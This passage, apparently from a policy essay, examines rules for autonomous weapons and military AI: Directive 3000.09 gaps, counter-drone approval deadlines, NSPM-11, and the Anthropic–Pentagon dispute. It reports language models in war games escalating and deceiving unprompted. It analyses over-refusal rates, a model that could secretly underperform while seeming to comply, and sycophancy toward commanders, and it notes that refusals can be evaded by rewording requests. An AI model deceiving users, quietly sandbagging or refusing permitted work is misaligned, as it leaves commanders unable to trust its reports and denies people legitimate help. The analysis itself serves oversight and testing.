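| Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles | The Phalanx gun | They engage only equipment, to intercept attacks that are time-critical or could overwhelm the defence |
| Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels | A gun on an uncrewed boat that shoots down drones | They engage only equipment |
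| Non-lethal weapons that use no physical force | A jammer that selects drones by itself | They affect only equipment |

Defensive weapons that are exempt from senior review still need testing and a legal review. The exemptions are reasonable in principle, since the weapons respond to an attack and an operator can stop them. But the "equipment" they may target includes aircraft with people inside. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, one of the best-documented examples of deadly automation, would be exempt from senior review today. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for crewed bases, because it does not require the attack to be time-critical.

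Whether a weapon is exempt as semi-autonomous can depend on a setting. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether it attacks. A drone like this is exempt if nobody intends it to have an autonomous mode. The directive forbids commanders from using an exempt weapon autonomously without approval, but some weapons might need only a software change to operate that way.

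The rule on modified versions also leaves a gap. If the Army changes nothing but the enemy starts building convincing decoys out of civilian vans, the directive calls for monitoring and, if necessary, more testing. It is unclear whether the munition would also need a new senior review, because that rule concerns modified weapons.

### Waivers and secrecy

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not limit how long a waiver can last. A waiver covers only the senior approvals and their checklists, so the services must still test the weapon and review its legality.

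Congress now requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days after issuing it. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces the provision. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The rule also applies to any directive that replaces the present one.

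Thirty days is a long time in an air war as fast as the one against Iran, and most of a waived weapon's use could take place before Congress heard of it. The provision also does not cover exemptions, so an official who wanted to avoid attention would do better to classify a weapon as exempt than to ask for a waiver.

Nobody outside the government can say how strict the senior review is. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed a senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon outside the exemptions, or perhaps the prospect of a review deterred people from proposing one. A senior Pentagon expert said in August 2023 that the review process had begun under the new version of the directive, but the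 department has declined to discuss particular weapons.

The annual numbers of reviews, refusals, exemptions and waivers would show whether the approval process ever stops anything. Secrecy is easy to justify for a weapon's design but harder for these figures, because it is hard to see how an enemy could use them. Congress gets more information than the public does, because an earlier law requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act extended those reports to cover legal reviews.

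### British and Australian rules

Britain's main rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936: Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, whose first part appeared in November 2024. They cover the ministry's AI, from office software to weapons. Each main part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and refer serious ones to more senior people. The five principles behind the rules are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm.

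Britain's JSP 936 covers military AI, including systems that are not weapons. It would apply to a British equivalent of Maven, whereas Maven itself falls outside the American Directive 3000.09. The American directive covers weapons whether or not they use AI, so it is better suited to an older weapon like the Harpy, which selects radars by fairly simple rules and might not count as AI. For the weapons it covers, the American process also has a clearer point at which named officials must give or refuse approval. A ministry that wanted to cover both systems like Maven and weapons like the Harpy would need both kinds of rule.

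In a 2019 paper for the CCW's expert group, Australia called its approach a "system of control". Legal review is one of a series of checks that starts with design and continues through testing, operator certification, the choice of weapon for a mission and its use. The weapon is then evaluated after use, and the lessons are applied to the earlier stages. Continuing the checks after approval is sensible because a weapon's software can change. But the paper describes a procedure, and outsiders have as little evidence of how well it works as they do for the American one.

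### What the congressional watchdog found

The best public evidence about American practice concerns AI projects in general, not the senior review of weapons. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" policy. The policy consists of the five ethical principles, a 2021 memo's six "tenets" on matters such as governance and testing, and a 2022 plan that divided the work into 64 tasks.

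GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The projects included tools for recognising targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives most of the results:

| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
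| Do any of the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Has your organisation set up an oversight body, or started to? | 9 had |

The four projects with no identified risks may be more worrying than the six with identified risks, which news reports presented as a warning. Every AI system has some risks in military use, so an office that has found none has probably not looked hard enough or has not got that far. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in a report carried by KJZZ that some of the projects were in early stages. An early project can reasonably lack a monitoring plan, although the cheapest time to plan for monitoring is before engineers have built the system.

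Ten projects are also too few to represent the whole department, as GAO cautioned. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. The answers came from the officials themselves, mostly before the January 2026 strategy that required the department to move faster. Czyz also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and lack the force of a department instruction, so ignoring them does not necessarily break a rule.

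In February 2026 the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts. That is one person for every 126 of the 378 known uses, though its job is to provide guidance and expertise, and other offices implement most of the policy. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks were still unfinished.

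A council meant to help different parts of the Pentagon solve such problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), officials from four of the surveyed organisations said they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have helped with. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing, but by 22 October it had done neither.

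Independent testers have lost staff as well. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to fewer than 50, arguing that some of its work was redundant. Under Directive 3000.09 this office oversees the standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of the largest programmes and judges whether the results are good enough. The services run most tests themselves, so the cut did not halve the amount of testing, but it left the office with about half the people to do the same duties while the number of autonomous weapons is growing.

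### Ten days for a legal review

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of weapons against drones, writing that "the Department will take down barriers so our warfighters can take down drones" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Drones have repeatedly flown over American military bases, and the memo covers weapons to protect bases and other sites in the United States.

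The memo generally gives lawyers about ten days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the necessary information, according to the department's announcement, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The military services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a change has created a new risk. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues.

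Officials must also treat delay as an operational risk. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that leads the counter-drone effort, ExecutiveGov reports. If a request goes unanswered for 30 days, the requester informs Hegseth's office. Under a corrected version of the guidance dated 5 November, officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The department says none of this changes the rules on when troops may use the weapons.

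Much of the memo is sensible. Ten days is probably enough for a net gun or a simple jammer, especially if another service has already reviewed it. The deadline is more troubling for an interceptor that uses machine learning to tell a hostile drone from a light aircraft, because its lawfulness depends on test results that lawyers need time to question. The lawyers could still gain time by declaring the information incomplete, which stops the ten days from starting.

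Many of these weapons also fall under the exemption for supervised defence of bases, so the three senior officials never review them. The memo shortens the legal and safety reviews, which are among the few checks left for these weapons.

The duty to explain is also one-sided. An official who refuses a weapon must write down why and report it to a body whose purpose is to field such weapons quickly. The department announced no similar duty for an official who approves one. Most officials will therefore find it easier to approve a weapon than to refuse it, particularly if the evidence is doubtful. Requiring a short signed reason for both decisions would take little effort and remove the imbalance.

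### The case for speed and the case for caution

Slow approval can leave troops unprotected. Three soldiers died at Tower 22 in 2024 in a drone attack that better defences might have stopped. Drone makers on both sides in Ukraine change their designs within weeks, so a weapon may no longer work by the end of a year-long review. Hegseth said in January that staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years were "unacceptable", and called military AI a race. Troops who can't get an approved weapon may also improvise one that nobody has tested.

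Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Testing shows troops where a system stops working, which they need to know whether or not they care about the ethical principles. Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote in September of their "growing concern" that agencies were putting rapid adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

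Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on numbers that officials rarely have. Suppose, with invented figures, that drones kill an average of 0.2 people a month at a base, that a new interceptor would prevent all of these deaths, and that a full review takes three months. The delay then leads to 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 expected deaths. Suppose the interceptor also has a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that would make it shoot down a friendly aircraft with 12 people aboard, and the review would catch half of such flaws. The review then prevents 0.1 × 0.5 × 12 = 0.6 expected deaths, the same number that the delay causes. The base should have the interceptor now if the chance of a flaw is 2 per cent, but should wait if it is 30 per cent.

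The memo is therefore right to count delay as a risk. But commanders can weigh that risk against the risk of a flawed system only if someone has estimated how likely a flaw is, which requires testers. Recording the risk of inaction on every refusal, while halving the staff of the office that evaluates tests, will make the risk of delay look much more precisely known than the risk of a flaw.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because approval time includes both waiting and examination. If a file spends 80 days in a queue and ten on a lawyer's desk, the department could cut the total to ten days without weakening the review. Filling the empty posts would shorten the queue and give the department the faster approvals it wants. An earlier GAO report, from December 2025, made a similar point about weapons testing in general. It found that companies that are quick to develop complex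 products bring in testers early and test repeatedly as the design changes, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. Pentagon policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. The department fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

Some checks cannot go faster, however. If a munition needs 299 trials without a failure, it still needs all 299 when there is a deadline. An interim approval before then should restrict the munition to the conditions that testers have already covered.

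### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump addressed both speed and assurance in the memorandum NSPM-11, which he signed on 5 June 2026, as CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes. The White House text tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove unnecessary barriers. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term:

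| Term | Definition, in short | What it would mean for the radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It attacks only the listed radars over farmland in clear weather |
| Robustness | Maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended conditions | It still does so in dust, or when an enemy jams its navigation |
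| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | Engineers can train it to look for one radar model and ignore another |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action | Staff can see what it is doing and call off an attack |

The four properties are separate. For example, a munition can be steerable before launch but impossible to call back, so it is not controllable during the flight. Steerability is the newest of the four in military policy and suits language models, whose developers shape their behaviour through training and instructions. A steerable system can still be given bad objectives, so the separate requirement that systems operate in accordance with the law is essential.

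None of the definitions includes a threshold, so approving officials have no more guidance on how much is enough than under Directive 3000.09. But the memorandum ordered standardised test methods for national security AI within 120 days, and those could matter more than the definitions.

The memorandum also tells the Pentagon to review Directive 3000.09 every year. The deadline for the first update, set at 90 days, passed on 3 September 2026. No new text was public by 5 December, so outsiders can consult only the 2023 version. The Pentagon may have finished a new version without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine of April 2026. Withholding it would be a change of practice, because the department cleared the 2023 directive for public release, and contractors and allies rely on its definitions.

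The delay matters more because the organisations that work under the directive are changing. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that its planners want it to have purchasing powers like those of a military service. Under the present directive, the services design, test and submit autonomous weapons for approval, while combatant commanders use them as approved. The new command might do both, which would give its leaders a strong interest in getting approval for weapons they had bought and were waiting to use.

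The directive already gives the commander of one such body, US Special Operations Command, the same duties as the services to test weapons, arrange legal reviews and submit them to the senior officials. The simplest solution would be to extend these duties to the new command and have testers from outside it judge the results.

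## Who decides what a general-purpose AI model may do for the military?

Lawyers and testers review a weapon for a stated purpose, but staff can use the same general-purpose language model to translate a repair manual, summarise intercepted messages or draft a plan of attack. The model's maker usually sells it with rules about permitted uses, and the government has its own rules. In 2026, a disagreement over two of these rules led the Pentagon to ban one of its main AI suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude.

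### Three places for a limit

Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, and the refusals work even on a classified network that the developers cannot access. But a model has only the text and images it receives, so it may not be able to tell what a request is for. For example, a request to sort forty sets of coordinates by their distance from a road might come from a relief convoy or from software that assigns targets to drones. Training also makes refusal likely but not certain, so a user may get around it by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts.

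A company's usage terms can forbid a purpose that the model could not detect, but they depend on the customer keeping its promise to follow them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could do little to enforce its terms on Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies. The company can't see the military's prompts or how the military uses the model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can interrupt a harmful conversation, but Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read.

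The government can set limits through its contracts, its orders and the way it builds its systems. It can discipline an officer who breaks an order, which no company can do. It can also keep a model disconnected from a weapon's controls, which is more reliable than telling the model not to fire. But the people these limits restrain can also change them.

| Place | What it can enforce | What it misses |
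|---|---|---|
| Training | Refusal of requests that are recognisably forbidden, even without a link to the company | Forbidden purposes behind ordinary requests |
| Usage terms | The company's right to object, sue or stop supplying new models | Breaches the company cannot see |
| Government contracts, orders and system design | Who may use the model, what it connects to, and penalties for misuse | Uses the government itself decides to allow |

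### The uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for the military were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

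That autumn, during talks about a new Pentagon platform, officials asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to the company's undisputed account, Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he said, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called the threats contradictory, because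 the department would be treating the company as a danger in one case and its product as essential in the other.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human in the loop. Amodei supported the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, but said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance on the basis of democratic values. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

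Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal, nor weapons that operate "without human involvement", according to WFMD. The dispute was therefore less about current plans than about who could rule out future ones. That matters because plans change, and within two months the military had approved a targeting doctrine that foresaw a possible need for completely autonomous systems.

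### The ban

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The United States attacked Iran the next day, and the military used Claude in that war despite the ban.

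Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter was much narrower than the announcement and covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

The official justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that the company was seeking an "operational veto". In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the two limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

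Michael also warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a model running on the military's systems, and the government did not rebut it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

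### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
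| Must the motive be bad? | Yes | No |
| Free speech and due process | The government violated both | The government violated neither |
| Result | The court struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar it from department work |

Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In Lin's view, openly insisting on contract terms does not make a supplier a potential saboteur, and the Pentagon was always free to choose another supplier.

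Two of the three appeals court judges found that training restrictions into Claude counted as "manipulating" its design (the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). They had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). They also took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail (The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*). The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this law too.

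The two courts seem to have interpreted the same episodes differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This is probably the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin discussed. She noted that the agency was using the commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

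The appeals court's reading of "manipulate" could affect other companies, because developers train every major commercial model to refuse some requests. It does not automatically make those companies supply chain risks, since the secretary must still reasonably find a significant risk. But the court's reasoning applies much better to refusals built into a model than to the two disputed limits, which, according to Lin, were purely contractual for military use.

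On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

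On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That list is longer than the one in Lin's account of the talks, which says the company was still refusing two uses in February.

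### What other laboratories accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The contract language it published allows use for all lawful purposes and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. It presented these arrangements as protecting limits much like Anthropic's.

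The clause on weapons applies only where some other rule requires human control. The Pentagon's directive does not ban weapons that select their own targets, so an approved autonomous weapon could satisfy the clause. The cloud arrangement may restrict the military more in practice, because a drone that has lost its link cannot use a model in a distant data centre. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", and he later apologised for its tone.

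Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. Google's classified agreement, as The Information described it in April, allows any lawful government purpose. It states that the system is not intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. That statement might help a critic or a court interpret the agreement, but it leaves operational decisions with the government.

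### The argument for the government

Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, but citizens have no vote on a company's usage policy. Commanders also need to know before a battle which tools will work. If five suppliers each forbid something different, a military staff that combines their models might not know what its own system will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical software "reserves control over lawful military uses".

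This argument is strongest against requiring a company's permission case by case. If officers had to call the company during an operation, its executives would take part in a military decision without the necessary intelligence, training or legal responsibility. The argument is weaker against a limit that both sides know before they sign, because the military can plan around it or buy something else, as it does when a manufacturer will not certify an engine for desert use.

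However, the six-month phase-out and the use of Claude in Iran suggest that the Pentagon could not replace the model immediately. A supplier that is hard to replace has more power over operations than its contract gives it, even if it never threatens to use that power.

### The argument for the makers

One argument for Anthropic's position is that a developer can know more about how its model fails than a customer does. Developers see failures across millions of conversations and thousands of tests, while a customer may see only a good demonstration. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based the proposed limits on its understanding of how its models fail, and that it was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. A company that expects its product to kill the wrong people also has a moral reason not to supply it for that use, even if the use is legal.

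Tests of language models on the law of war support the concern about reliability, but they don't settle how much failure is acceptable. The Pentagon might put the model inside a larger system with other sensors and strict operating limits, and test the whole system better than Anthropic could. The Pentagon would then know more than Anthropic about that particular use.

A refusal based on reliability should therefore come with evidence and a condition for lifting it. Anthropic could publish the error rates behind its refusal and state what test results would end it. The Pentagon could run the same tests independently. If they still disagreed, the company could decline the work and the government could seek another supplier. Testing can't settle the dispute over the surveillance limit, because a more accurate model would make the surveillance more effective, which is what Amodei fears.

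Congress could resolve more of the dispute than either side can. If a statute prohibited a use, a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would exclude it whichever company supplied the model, and an elected body would have decided. Until then, these limits depend largely on policies that the executive can change by itself under the government's position, and on which company wins the contract under Anthropic's.

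### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

NSPM-11, the national security memorandum that Trump signed in June, took the government's position in its dispute with one supplier and made it policy for all suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no commercial entity "possesses the capability" to disable or degrade an AI system their personnel depend on, or to prevent its use. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can ensure this "through contractual clauses or other means".

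A contract can forbid a company from switching off a service, but the company may still be able to. To remove that capability, an agency would have to run the model on computers it controls, as the military did with Claude Gov. A model in a supplier's cloud fits the memorandum less well, even if the supplier has accepted all lawful uses. It is also unclear whether training a model to refuse a task gives its maker a capability to "prevent use". The appeals court's later reasoning suggests the government could argue that it does.

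Under the White House text, agency heads must also, as far as the law permits, terminate contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agencies may end a contract for default (the company failed to perform) or for convenience (the government no longer wants the contract). They can grant waivers of up to a year, for instance for urgent operations or testing, and must report each waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

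Those policies require AI to be reliable as well as available, so a company that refuses to let its model be used where it is unreliable could claim to be following them, while an agency could cite the same refusal as grounds for termination. The memorandum does not specify how many refusals make a pattern. The policy of buying from several suppliers is easier to defend, because it protects operations against a refusal, a bankruptcy or a technical failure without anyone having to decide who was right. Critics are more concerned about what agencies will do with the models. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accuses the text of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

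### Models in simulated crises

If the government may use a model for any lawful purpose, it needs to know what advice the model tends to give. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early experiment on this in 2024. In each simulation, one language model played eight fictional countries, choosing their actions from 27 options that ranged from waiting to a nuclear attack. Each simulation lasted 14 turns and began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races but rarely launched nuclear attacks. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most unpredictably violent.

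Those models are now obsolete. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran games in which two models led rival nuclear powers, using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal didn't have to match the action, so a model could signal restraint and then attack. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total.

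At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, but full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing badly. They also used deception without being told to. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

The 95 per cent figure represents 20 of 21 games. Even if the games were independent, the true rate for games of this kind could be anywhere from about 76 to nearly 100 per cent, and they were not independent because the same three models played all of them. The results are much weaker evidence about real crises. The models played leaders, whereas a military would use them to advise people who can ignore them. Nothing real was at stake, and the models may have treated the game as the kind of fiction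 or strategy exercise in which someone usually fires a missile. The results also depend heavily on the rules of the game, as the effect of the deadline shows.

Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and compared their choices with those of language models. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they differed significantly on individual actions. When a model simulated a discussion among players, the players agreed with one another far too readily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

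*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing from escalation to the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. It cites earlier research showing that a model's answers can change with the formatting of a question or the order of the options. A military staff could check for this by asking a model the same question with the options reordered. If the model recommends a blockade when that is option A, but recommends negotiation when the blockade is moved to option D, the staff should not rely on either recommendation.

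War games are therefore more useful for finding faults in a model than for predicting wars. Testers can repeat the same crisis with and without a deadline, with more peaceful options to choose from, and with the two countries' names swapped. A model whose advice changes a lot with these details needs more work, however aggressive it is on average.

### What to require of an adviser model

A specification for a military adviser model has to define when the model may refuse a request. Soldiers have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, and targeting software leaves fewer soldiers in a position to do so. A model that refuses to plan an attack on a hospital, after the user has stated that only patients are inside, replaces a small part of the protection those soldiers provided. The opposing view is that a model should never refuse, because it is a tool and the officer is responsible for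 obeying the law.

Refusal works badly in doubtful cases. In an invented example, staff make 10,000 requests, of which 20 are unlawful. The model refuses 19 of those, but also 1 per cent of the lawful ones, which is about 100. Only 16 per cent of its refusals are right, and staff will soon look for ways round them. The specification should limit refusal to a short list of clear cases and have the model send doubtful ones to a lawyer with its reasons. A refusal during an air raid can also kill people, so testers should measure wrongful refusals as carefully as wrongful compliance.

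Whatever the list contains, the model must refuse openly. It should identify the part of the task it has not done, so that staff can use another tool or do the work themselves. A model that appeared to comply but produced a weaker plan would be far more dangerous, because its users would act on that plan. Testers can check for this by comparing a model's work on tasks close to the forbidden ones with its work on equally difficult tasks that nobody would expect it to refuse.

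Dissent is useful much more often than refusal. For each plan, a model advising an officer could give the best reason against it and at least one alternative that uses less force, including waiting. It would then carry out the officer's lawful decision without further argument. The main danger is that the model will agree with whoever is in charge. Testers could give it the same 200 cases twice, the second time with one added sentence saying that the general favours a strike. If it recommends 60 strikes the first time and 90 the second, the 30 extra recommendations come from the general's opinion, since the evidence has not changed. Too much dissent also fails, because officers ignore warnings that appear on every plan, and a single serious objection is more useful to them than many routine ones.

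The adviser should separate what its sources report from what it has inferred, and state what new information would change its recommendation. It should also show when its advice is unstable. If staff ask it the same question 20 times and it recommends striking 11 times and waiting nine times, the officer should see that count. An officer who sees only one of the answers will think the case is much clearer than it is.

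The contract should record these requirements, because retraining could alter any of them. The maker would have to disclose what it has trained the model to refuse, and the military would test each new version before using it. Commanders could still overrule the adviser's objections but should not be able to switch them off or delete the record of them.
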